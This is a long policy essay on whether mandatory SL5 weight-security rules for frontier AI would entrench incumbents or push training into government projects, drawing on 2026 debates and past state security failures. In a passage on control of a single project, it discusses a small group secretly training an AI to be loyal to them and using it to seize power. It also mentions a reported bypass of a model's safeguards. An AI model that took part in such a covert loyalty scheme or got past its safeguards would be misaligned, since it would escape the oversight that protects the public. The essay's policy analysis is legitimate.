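Critics of AI regulation made a broader version of this argument throughout 2026. The best known, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, called federal testing and approval of models a "DMV for AI" in August, after the American driving-test offices notorious for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account of his remarks, quotes his prediction that the system would become "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control the rules. He also expected it to let China win the AI race.

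EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sacks objected to a proposal to apply rules from a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. Leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks said a threshold so far below the frontier would burden smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. He said the proposal came from sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

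*The American Conservative* argues most directly that only wealthy, established companies could afford to meet the burdens. It also warns that the government will come to depend on a few AI suppliers and protect them from failure. David Strom writes for Hot Air that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to admit to every company have financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

An SL5 condition could plausibly leave the companies private but dependent on the state for help that their challengers can't get. The investor Marc Andreessen has described a similar arrangement. According to PJ Media, he said Biden administration officials had told him AI would be a game of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", which would protect them from competition and control them. This is his recollection of private meetings, and he said he was paraphrasing part of it.

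When Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, the large Chicago meatpackers already supported federal inspection because it had reopened European markets to their products, according to Malone News. They fought mainly over who would pay for it, and they won, so the Treasury kept paying the inspectors. The economist Patrick Newman, whom the article cites, argues that the law extended compliance costs to the packers' smaller competitors. If a government paid for SL5 only at the sites of today's leading developers, the requirement could similarly burden their smaller competitors.

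Amodei replies that the regulation he supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This is a good answer for start-ups that build applications or small models, if the threshold is high enough. It doesn't help a company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for SL5 before training its first competitive model, while an incumbent could pay for it with revenue from earlier models.

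Another reply is that a rule may benefit its supporters and still be justified. Whether Anthropic gains from weight security has little bearing on whether a foreign state could steal its weights. Anthropic doesn't have SL5, so requiring it from day one would stop its next training run as well. But a halt might suit a company with a strong existing model, because nobody else could get a licence to train a better one. The companies with the most popular models when the rule took effect would gain the most, whether or not they had supported the rule.

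Most of the critics have testing and audits in mind, which cost far less than an SL5 site, so their argument about fixed costs applies even more strongly to SL5. Some people who favour preparing for stricter rules share the concern. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five tests for any intervention. Two of these are that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers and countries, and that it should not create a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. An SL5 condition imposed from day one in a single country would do badly on both.

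### Secure sites for rent

Smaller developers could avoid most of the fixed cost if they could rent a secure site for the length of a training run. IFP proposes full-scale sites that the government would own and public-private partnerships would run. It doesn't propose them specifically for small developers, but nothing in the design prevents small developers from renting them.

Suppose the $30 billion facility lasts ten years and its owner recovers $3 billion a year in rent. A developer that rented the whole site for three months would pay $750 million, before electricity, staff, interest and replacement chips. That is about a fifth of what Mistral raised in its latest funding round, so the rent would be expensive but possible for a company of that size. If the government charged less than the full cost, even smaller companies could afford to use the site.

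A tenant would have costs beyond the rent. It would have to vet its researchers and either have its own secure offices for them or move them to the site. After the run, the weights would have to stay on an SL5 network, and the tenant would keep paying for space there until the model was obsolete.

Sharing a site also creates new security problems. Rival developers would work in the same buildings and need protection from each other's employees. A site with six developers' weights would be a more attractive target than a site with one developer's. A foreign intelligence service might spend more to get in, and it would have more people to try to recruit. The operator would have to wipe or replace equipment between training runs, and the next tenant would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

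Someone would also have to decide who trains first. If six developers each wanted the site for three months, the last would wait 15 months and might start with an obsolete design. A government operator could hold a lottery or auction places, though an auction would again favour the richest developers. The operator could also put its preferred companies first, and an applicant without a site of its own would have no alternative.

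Large cloud companies could build SL5 sites and rent them out, so the government would not have to schedule their use. Amazon and Google already supply computing to Anthropic. But the companies likely to rent out these sites also train their own models, so a small developer would depend on a competitor for its licence and the safety of its weights.

Small developers would rely on the sites more than large ones would, whoever owned them. If the government owned them, Google could train on its own property with some government help while a smaller rival trained only on government property. The smaller company would then be more state-backed than Google, even though the government's aim was to preserve competition.

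### Unequal effects between countries

The help that only a government can supply varies by country. A small country may have money and skilled engineers but no intelligence service that could offer as much as American agencies. Its developers would have to ask an ally for help, and the ally's own intelligence service might be among the attackers that SL5 is supposed to stop. To meet the standard in full, a French company would have to keep out the NSA as well as Chinese and Russian intelligence services.

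Hardware adds to the dependence. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard* reports that Mistral uses chips from the American company Nvidia in its French and Swedish data centres. If the US government released anti-tamper designs only to approved customers, it could decide which foreign developers were able to reach SL5.

Countries without their own frontier developers would depend on foreign models and could lose access to them. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its strongest models. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, and they returned only after some time. The French politician Bruno Retailleau said at the time that a country dependent on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. An SL5 condition that left frontier training to a few American sites would make such an order more powerful,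 because foreign users would have fewer alternatives.

For this reason, governments may support a national developer even when the economics are poor. Luxembourg invested in Mistral's latest funding round, according to cash.ch's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein*. So did the Scaleup Europe Fund, which contains EU money, and President Macron has told French public offices to use Mistral in place of American tools. A company whose government is already a customer or political ally would find it easier to ask for vetting and threat warnings than one without those ties, though the support doesn't in itself make Mistral's weights more secure.

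In a country where the state directs its technology companies closely, a developer might get vetted staff and a guarded site without having to negotiate for them. If several countries adopted SL5 conditions together, the rule could therefore favour the developers least independent of their governments. An American company in a dispute with the White House might wait longer for clearances than a less capable rival on good terms with it.

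### Developers that publish their weights

SL5 is incompatible with some developers' business models, however much they spend on security. Mistral's selling point, for example, is that customers can download its models and run them on their own machines. A developer could guard a model during training and then publish it, but the protection would end on release.

A licensing body could let developers publish the weights of models it judged safe. SL5 during training would still be useful, because it would prevent theft before the tests were finished and leave the developer free to withhold the weights if the model proved dangerous. Sacks and others accuse Amodei of trying to hobble open-weight competitors, but he says that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that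 he denies ever having advocated a ban and wants the same mandatory safety tests for open and closed models.

This compromise would offer little to a developer that wants to publish frontier models. The most capable models are the most likely to fail the tests, and few investors would pay for SL5 training if the regulator might then forbid the release meant to earn their money back. Such a developer would probably train below the licensing threshold or give up training. Mistral has already begun to shift its business towards data centres and engineering services, and now hosts a Chinese open-weight model alongside its own.

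Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open models, which they said make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Google and Meta signed too, and OpenAI joined later. Several of these companies also train closed models at or near the frontier, so they would still have something to sell under an SL5 condition, unlike a company that published all its models.

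Published models also limit what SL5 can achieve, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one anyone can download. If Moonshot's model really is nearly level with GPT-6 Astra, a foreign state that stole Astra's weights would gain little general ability. It might still gain a great deal in a particular field such as hacking, because an overall score can hide large differences in individual fields. A regulator could measure the gap in each field before deciding that a new model needed SL5.

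## Would frontier training move into government projects, and would the weights be safer there?

An SL5 condition would give frontier developers a strong reason to accept government help, and it might lead some to train on a government-owned site. It would give the government a much weaker reason to take over a developer or run the training itself. It is unclear whether the weights would be safer in government hands, because US agencies with guards, clearances and isolated networks have lost bomb designs and hacking tools to insiders.

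### Why some people expect a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government project in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental work. He had several reasons, including safety and the danger of letting a chief executive control so powerful a technology, but he thought security alone was "sufficient to necessitate the government project".

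Aschenbrenner argued that a private company probably couldn't protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. Protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for classified information) and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. It would also take infrastructure that only a government can provide, eventually including physical defence of the data centres. Situational Awareness, his essay series, describes AI companies as barely able to keep out amateurs. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside these companies would probably help to trigger a government project.

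Most of these measures are compatible with private ownership, as the defence industry shows, and Aschenbrenner didn't expect literal nationalisation. He compared the arrangement he expected to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought the cloud companies, AI developers and government might form a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure location. He likened the technology to a weapon of mass destruction, and considered the project he described unusually private for one, because private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one. No such merger had taken place by the start of December 2026, though his forecast has up to two years left.

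Harris and Harris (2025), whose company Gladstone AI advises on AI and national security, reached a similar view in *America’s Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They think a secure project needs new data centres, because several teams studying whether existing ones could be converted had provisionally concluded that they couldn't. They also want intelligence agencies to help design the buildings and the AI chips from the start, since the agencies know about classified methods of attack that a company would not plan for. One former military security specialist told them he wouldn't trust a chip against a hostile state unless the NSA or CIA had helped design it.

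Some of Harris and Harris's evidence is impossible to check. Unnamed insiders told them that states regularly stole leading models' weights, and they blacked out many passages in the published version. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Their claims go well beyond the public record, which contains no confirmed theft, although thefts by a competent intelligence service would be unlikely to appear there.

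Even so, Harris and Harris don't recommend that the government run the project. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some serving officials, doubted that it could manage the work day to day. Frontier AI changes quickly, and the people in charge have to commit staff and money faster than a department usually can. Harris and Harris favour a public-private partnership in which a department, probably Energy, would oversee the project and its security while the AI companies did the technical work. They also want much better security at the existing companies, whether or not a national project goes ahead.

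### Control without a takeover

A government can gain a great deal of control over a developer without buying it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, calls this "soft nationalization" and predicts that it will advance in stages. The state would first demand information, such as test results and the size of computing clusters, and then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Later it would bring the companies into classified work, give them priority for chips and power, and provide secure facilities for selected models. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis occurred.

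An SL5 licence would start as conditional permission. But if a developer needed cleared staff, classified warnings and perhaps a secure site to get one, it would soon have the close working relationship with government that The Cairo Review places at the later stage. A weight-security rule could therefore speed up soft nationalisation even if the government never decided to nationalise.

The magazine lists four events that might push Washington further: a model crossing a recognised threshold in hacking, biology or research; the government learning of an important training run too late; the armed forces coming to depend on frontier models; and a Chinese breakthrough. Weight theft isn't on the list, but discovering that China had stolen a leading model would probably have a similar effect to a Chinese breakthrough.

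A direct government takeover would raise disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution. The AI companies are also tied to other businesses through contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy. The Cairo Review therefore expects them to become like defence contractors, privately owned but subject to clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

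The events of June 2026 support part of this forecast. President Trump's executive order that month kept the government's 30-day review of new models voluntary, but the government also restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a reported way around its safeguards. The government therefore controlled the model for a time without owning any part of the company, although nobody had settled which agency had the authority to impose the restriction.

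Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) gives further reasons to doubt that AGI development will merge into one project. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue and both make money. Governments can also pursue their security interests through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Hadshar and Davidson call their analysis a rough note and treat its conclusions as tentative.

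Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full state ownership and partial forms such as government shareholdings. He thinks competition shows which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI would start deciding which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes or general regulation. His objection also bears on an SL5 licence that leaves every company private, because if clearances and inspections are scarce, the officials who ration them will make some of the choices he wants to leave to the market.

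### A government-owned SL5 site

A government-owned, contractor-operated facility falls between a licensed private site and a government-run project. IFP has the most developed proposal for one. If the proposal's pilot sites succeeded, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction of full-scale facilities, with help from AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. The Defense Department would provide physical security, and the intelligence agencies would look for spies.

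IFP wants the government involved because it thinks no existing facility or plan can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states, and that nobody is likely to build such a facility without government support. IFP's claim covers the government's own facilities too. A former cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the government could build a suitable facility, but called it a "mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size that had needed so much specialised equipment at short notice.

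Nobody has shown that a state can reach SL5 or bring a developer up to it, which is the argument's fourth premise. A government site would use much the same commercial chips as a private one and face the same unsolved problem of screening training data. Government ownership could help most with money and timing, because a government could pay for the site years before any one company needed it.

The government could afford the site far more easily than the whole of frontier AI. A $30 billion site would take about 2% of one year's federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris noted that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of that discretionary spending. The 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta come to about $730 billion, or roughly two-fifths. Harris and Harris would therefore keep private investors in a national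 project by giving them a share of the profits from any model it could safely sell, while the government paid for security and oversight.

IFP leaves open who would own the weights trained at the site. If the contract let a developer move its finished model back to its own servers and sell access to it, SL5 protection would end when the weights left the site. If the contract let the government forbid this, the developer would still belong to its shareholders but would lose control over its main product. Two sites with the same owner and the same security could therefore involve very different forms of state backing, depending on their contracts.

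Forethought suggests limiting a central project's power by having it carry out only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The companies would still compete for customers, but each would have to guard the weights it received. They would have to adapt the models inside the secure site to keep SL5, or the government would have to accept weaker protection for everything it shared.

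Recruiting staff could be difficult. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. The same article reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers, judged by where they earned their first degree, come from China, so many might fail or never finish a government background check. Nevo replied that SL5 would confine only the small groups who work directly on the weights. An SL5 licence would also weaken Ball's objection, since no American start-up could train a frontier model without similar restrictions. Engineers could still go abroad or work on something else.

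### What the Defense Production Act allows

If companies refused to join a government project, the president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities involved. A president could order cloud companies to serve the government's project first. If the project needed enough of their computing, nobody else would have the machines for a frontier training run, even though no company had changed owners.

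Hastings-Woodhouse says a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Under the act, before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced AI chips might pass this test, but a company could challenge the finding. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

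The act no longer lets the president seize a company's property, because Congress let its requisition power lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had already limited what a president could do without such a power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it ruled that neither Congress nor the constitution had authorised President Truman to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress could nationalise an AI developer by law, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading developer.

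So far the government has applied the act to AI mainly to obtain information. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. The Trump administration withdrew that order in January 2025.

The same law could also help developers stay private. For example, the government could use it to prioritize a private SL5 site's orders for transformers or secure chips. Harris and Harris want the president to use the act to exempt secure AI clusters from environmental reviews, though a White House official warned them that such exemptions can be legally difficult.

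A government with a licensing law might not need the Defense Production Act. It could refuse licences for private sites and offer developers places at its own, and they would join because they had no other lawful way to train. A court might see this as ordinary safety regulation, even if it affected the industry in much the same way as an order to join.

### What the calls for ownership in 2026 were about

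On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was staying out of it. Senator Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company.

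Other proposals drew on older examples of public ownership. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim recalls that Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid to lease a government dam on the Tennessee River and later set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Kim describes calls for similar public involvement in computing, electricity and data, along with "golden shares" that would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk.

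The AI companies' leaders asked for regulation instead. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Amodei suggested on 30 November that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

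| Who | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Possible government stakes in AI companies | A share of the gains |
| Senator Sanders | Public ownership of half of each large AI company | A larger share of the gains |
| Ackerman | Nationalisation | Oligarchs' control over jobs, freedom and safety |
| Kim | More public control of computing, power and data | Concentrated private power and unequal benefits |
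| The Pentagon, early 2026 | Military use of Claude without Anthropic's restrictions | Who decides which military uses are acceptable |
| AI company leaders | Binding regulation | The danger of losing control of AI |

Weight theft isn't the main reason for any of these demands. Amodei wants security requirements that rise with a model's capability, but he wants a regulator to enforce them on private companies. The politicians who have pressed hardest about stolen weights, such as Khanna, have asked the companies for information and haven't called for a state takeover.

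A government could satisfy most of the demands in the table without making any model harder to steal. If it bought half of Anthropic's shares, it would receive half of any dividends, but the weights would stay on the same servers behind the same defences. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which remains a commercial company. A large shareholding could weaken an SL5 rule, because refusing a licence would reduce the value of the government's investment.

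The political pressure could still affect how an SL5 condition worked. A president who wanted government stakes in AI companies could ask for shares in return for clearances or a place at a secure site. The company would then be partly state-owned for reasons that had little to do with protecting its weights from spies.

### How well have states kept their secrets?

The case for a government site depends on governments protecting secrets better than companies do. The Manhattan Project is an obvious test because it had much of what SL5 calls for. According to AI Frontiers, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was a remote, fenced town that didn't appear on maps, and the authorities tightly controlled its outside contact.

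Soviet intelligence still had sources inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944, gave it a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. British security had cleared him despite his communist past, and the Americans accepted that clearance. Theodore Hall, who joined Los Alamos at 18, volunteered to spy for the Soviets. The US Army assigned George Koval, an agent of Soviet military intelligence, to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

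The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. American codebreakers had found the evidence against Fuchs in Soviet messages only shortly before the test, about four years after he passed on the most important material. Hall never faced charges, and Koval's role became widely known only in 2007. The project's security kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but failed against Soviet intelligence, which tried hardest to get them.

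The Soviets also had more work left after stealing the bomb design than a thief would have today after stealing weights. They still had to produce plutonium and build a weapon, which took them until 1949. A thief with a suitable data centre could run a stolen model within days. A government that protected weights only as well as the Manhattan Project protected the bomb would therefore gain little time.

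Hacking tools are a closer comparison, since they are digital files that a thief can use almost at once. In 2016 a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, copied a large part of the agency's collection from an isolated network. The CIA's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure would be enough to hold several frontier models. The review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. Schulte's unit had prioritized building new tools over securing existing ones.

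The CIA learned of the loss about a year later, in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files. The review acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. Even an intelligence agency with an isolated network can miss a theft of this size, as a private developer might.

The NSA suffered a similar loss. Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools. In May 2017 attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

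The NSA had already tightened its rules after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to treat trusted insiders as a real threat. It required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and introduced independent audits. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, so the thieves may have taken them before these changes took effect. The release is therefore better evidence of the agency's security before Snowden's leak than after it.

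The theft of vetting files from the Office of Personnel Management, announced in 2015, is weaker evidence. In May 2014 officials expelled one intruder without noticing another, who went on to copy the files. The office was a civilian agency whose inspector general had criticised its poor security for years. The theft shows how a project could lose information through another agency, though not that a purpose-built AI site would fail. A thief with the vetting files could learn which researchers had debts, foreign relatives or other weaknesses.

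These cases are all failures, which makes states look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Failures tend to come out, while a secret that a government keeps may stay unknown for decades, so nobody knows how many secrets states have kept for each one they have lost. The United States flew the F-117 stealth aircraft, built by the private company Lockheed, for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. Soviet intelligence may have known about it, but the case shows that a government working closely with a private company can keep a large project out of public view.

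A government site that followed strict rules would probably be safer than an ordinary company data centre is today. Most AI companies have had only a few years to learn what intelligence agencies have practised for generations, and no developer claims it can stop top-priority state operations. But the CIA lost files despite having a closed network and cleared staff, because it neglected basic controls. If a government ordered its AI project to beat China above all else, the managers would have the same reason as a company to put speed ahead of security.

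### One big target or several smaller ones?

Centralisation would give thieves fewer targets. If five developers have models of similar value, a thief needs to break into only one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. A single project might also have more money for security and closer contact with intelligence agencies.

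But the risk would probably not stay at 10%. Forethought points out that a single project might provoke stronger attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defences were ready. An intelligence service that had divided its best people among five companies could assign them all to one target. In this example, centralisation would stop reducing the risk if it made the surviving project about four times as likely to have its weights stolen as each of the five had been.

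The example may also overstate the risk of having five projects. If all five used the same chips and the main danger was a hidden flaw in those chips, their risks would be correlated, and adding projects would increase the overall risk less. A thief who robbed the company with the weakest security might also get a model well behind the leader's.

Some risks depend on the size of the whole effort rather than the number of projects. Suppose each of the five companies lets 20 people read the weights, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak among the 100 people is about 63%. It would stay the same if the companies merged and all 100 had access to the same model. If the merged project needed to give only 40 people access, the chance would fall to about 33%. Forethought warns that a very large single project could have more people and buildings to protect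 than the separate companies did.

The balance also depends on who is trying to steal the weights. A criminal group couldn't increase its effort much, so a single well-defended site would probably keep it out. China could put in much more effort, and an American state project might persuade it to do so. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to stop models spreading to many weaker groups than to stop China from stealing them. This weakens SL5 as a reason to centralise, because SL5 is meant to stop states like China.

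A single site is also easier to sabotage. Harris and Harris say its power demand would make it impossible to hide. A special forces operator who visited a data centre with them thought an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris say a fairly cheap fix would block this attack, but the basic problem would remain.

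If sabotage closed a country's only SL5 site, its government would have to stop work or move to a data centre with weaker protection, where the weights would be easier to steal. Harris and Harris regard this as a reason to defend the site against physical attack as well as spying. It is also a reason to build a second SL5 site, which would also need guarding but would let work continue at the same level of security.

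Forethought argues that the government could, in principle, provide or require strong security at several projects. The practical obstacle is the supply of capable people. If the government had enough good investigators, inspectors and testers for only two sites, spreading them over five could leave all five below SL5. Two or three well-protected sites might then be safer than a single site or many, and the government wouldn't need to own them.

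### Who would control a single project?

The main objection to a single project is that it would give a few people too much power. Forethought thinks centralising is probably harmful overall for this reason, but stresses its uncertainty. A single project would have no domestic rival to expose its abuses or offer the public a better service. It would also work more closely with the president, because the government would not have to divide its limited attention among several projects. A small group might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and few people outside the project would have the expertise to notice. In the worst case, the group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

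Aschenbrenner replies that private control is no safer. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might be able to overthrow the government. The institutions that restrain the American state, including courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, have lasted for centuries, but he thinks AI companies' special governance arrangements failed their first test. He adds that countries don't control nuclear weapons by giving many private companies their own arsenals.

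This is a strong argument against leaving the companies unregulated, but a weaker one against licensing private developers, who would already answer to courts and regulators. It also relies on people being able to refuse orders. A general seizing power needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, while someone who controls a very capable AI may need far fewer helpers. Harris and Harris favour deep government involvement, yet they warn that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence could hold more power than any previous leader.

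Forethought considers ways to make a single project safer, such as letting companies compete to sell access to its models and legally restricting what it may do with its money and influence. Forethought doubts these would be strong enough, because a government could reverse them later. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts, which Congress would give legal power to approve or block the training of new models. A separate team would monitor risks, internal auditors would examine how managers handled them, and staff would have a protected way to object.

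Harris and Harris see a conflict between such oversight and security, since every additional person who knows about the project's decisions could leak them. The conflict is less severe for the weights, because a board member can read test results, question researchers and stop a training run without being able to copy the model. The project could have dozens of overseers and still keep the number of people with access to the weights in the low tens.

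Overseers still depend on what the project shows them, and rival developers would be better able to notice claims that didn't make sense. Several private companies training at separate SL5 sites would preserve some of that outside expertise. But if they all relied on one government for clearances and licences, they might hesitate to accuse it of misusing its own models.

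## Can phased requirements keep private developers in?

Under a phased requirement, developers must add security as models become more capable, as time passes, or both. Private developers could keep training while they built towards SL5, whereas a rule that required SL5 immediately would stop them all. But an SL5 site takes years to build, and a model's abilities can pass a danger threshold in months. If a licence required construction only after tests had found a dangerous model, developers would still have to stop training while they built the site. A better rule would set dates for construction and require the full protections to be switched on once models reach a specified capability.

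### A licence that starts with disclosure

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described how a licensing scheme could grow out of fairly light duties. A developer would notify the government before a frontier training run, explain how it protects its systems, report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Each duty would then become stricter.

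The security duty begins with the developer telling the government what physical and cyber protections it has against theft of the weights and interference with training. As models become more capable, officials turn these descriptions into binding standards. Belfield gives RAND's five security levels as an example. Around SL4 and SL5, the highest levels, companies may need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies.

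The duty to notify would gradually become a training licence. At first the developer would only announce a run. Later it would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the security around it and the plans for testing it. This might take the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually a regulator would approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

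To enforce this, the government would control access to chips, so a developer that refused oversight couldn't assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres used their machines, and might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

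The scheme suits an industry with few companies, because a regulator could examine every application individually. Belfield expected only a handful of companies to be capable of frontier training, each starting one or two runs a year. He also expected compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of development, which is plausible for a risk assessment but much less certain for an SL5 site. He doesn't specify when a developer would have to move from one security level to the next.

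Belfield's paper also shows how phasing could lead to a state-backed project. Alongside the licensing scheme, it proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training at highly secure facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects. A government could adopt the licences without the partnership, but one that had spent years helping companies towards SL5 might find the merger a fairly small step.

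### Four ways to stage the demand

The table compares four designs that a legislature could write into a licence.

| Design | What raises the demand | What the developer shows before a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Measured or predicted abilities | Security to match the model it expects to produce | Tests may find a dangerous ability after the weights exist |
| Dated deadlines | The calendar | The level in force on that date | Dates may not match the danger, and they can slip |
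| Readiness first | Dates for building, then an order to activate | Completed stages of an SL5 site | Attackers may get in before activation |
| Partial SL5 | A widening list of what SL5 must cover | SL5 for the weights or for finished models | Whatever remains outside SL5 is easier to steal |

If security requirements depended on capability, a developer would predict what its next model could do, and the regulator would assign the training run a security level based on that prediction. Tests during training would check the prediction. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues already works partly this way, since it reserves the strictest protection for "covered models" that pass certain capability thresholds. But the draft lets each organisation choose its own thresholds. A licensing body would have to set them itself, because otherwise a developer could avoid SL5 by choosing a high threshold.

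This design is fairly favorable to smaller developers. A company two years behind the leaders would reach the SL5 threshold two years later, when secure chips might be ordinary products and others might have solved the hardest engineering problems. It would still have to pay for SL5 before catching up.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. If a law required SL3 from 2027, SL4 from 2028 and SL5 from 2030, for example, chipmakers, builders and lenders would know when to expect demand. But if AI progress slowed, developers would have to buy top-tier security for models that hardly needed it. If progress accelerated, the most valuable models would exist before SL5 was required.

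Under the readiness design, a developer would build for SL5 but keep working at a lower level until told to switch. No developer is ready today, so a licence couldn't require full readiness immediately without causing the halt it was meant to avoid. It could require readiness in stages, such as an approved site design by one date, shielded racks and vetted staff by another, and then a rehearsal in which the developer cut the site off from the internet for a week and kept working. Until the regulator ordered activation, the developer would have to pay for construction, but its researchers wouldn't have to work in isolation.

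The Task Force planned for a company that decides for itself when to activate. A licence would give that decision to the regulator, which doesn't lose money when research slows down. Activation would then be more likely, though a cautious regulator might order it too early.

An intelligence service might break in while the site was still connected and leave malicious software behind. Activation would then seal that software in with the weights. To guard against this, the developer would have to wipe or replace many of its machines during the switch, and the licence should count that time toward the six months the Task Force allows for activation.

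The fourth design initially requires SL5 for only part of the developer's work. A licence could require it for the enclaves that hold the weights and leave research under looser rules. Researchers would have more freedom, but a foreign intelligence service could try to steal their methods. Alternatively, the licence could first require SL5 for finished models, since RAND has designed a site for running them that it thinks could be built now. The developer would train at SL3 or SL4, move the weights to the SL5 site soon after training, and delete all other copies.

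Suppose a run takes four months and the developer then uses the model for a year. The weights would have SL5 protection for the last 12 of those 16 months. That would leave a serious gap, because a state needs to succeed only once and could concentrate on the last weeks of training, when a saved checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model. The protection would still help against a thief who happened to get in after training.

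### What laws and bills already require

Disclosure requirements are already common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills with international rules and found that they repeatedly required frontier developers to keep a safety framework that includes security measures and to publish it, often in redacted form. These requirements match the start of Belfield's security phase.

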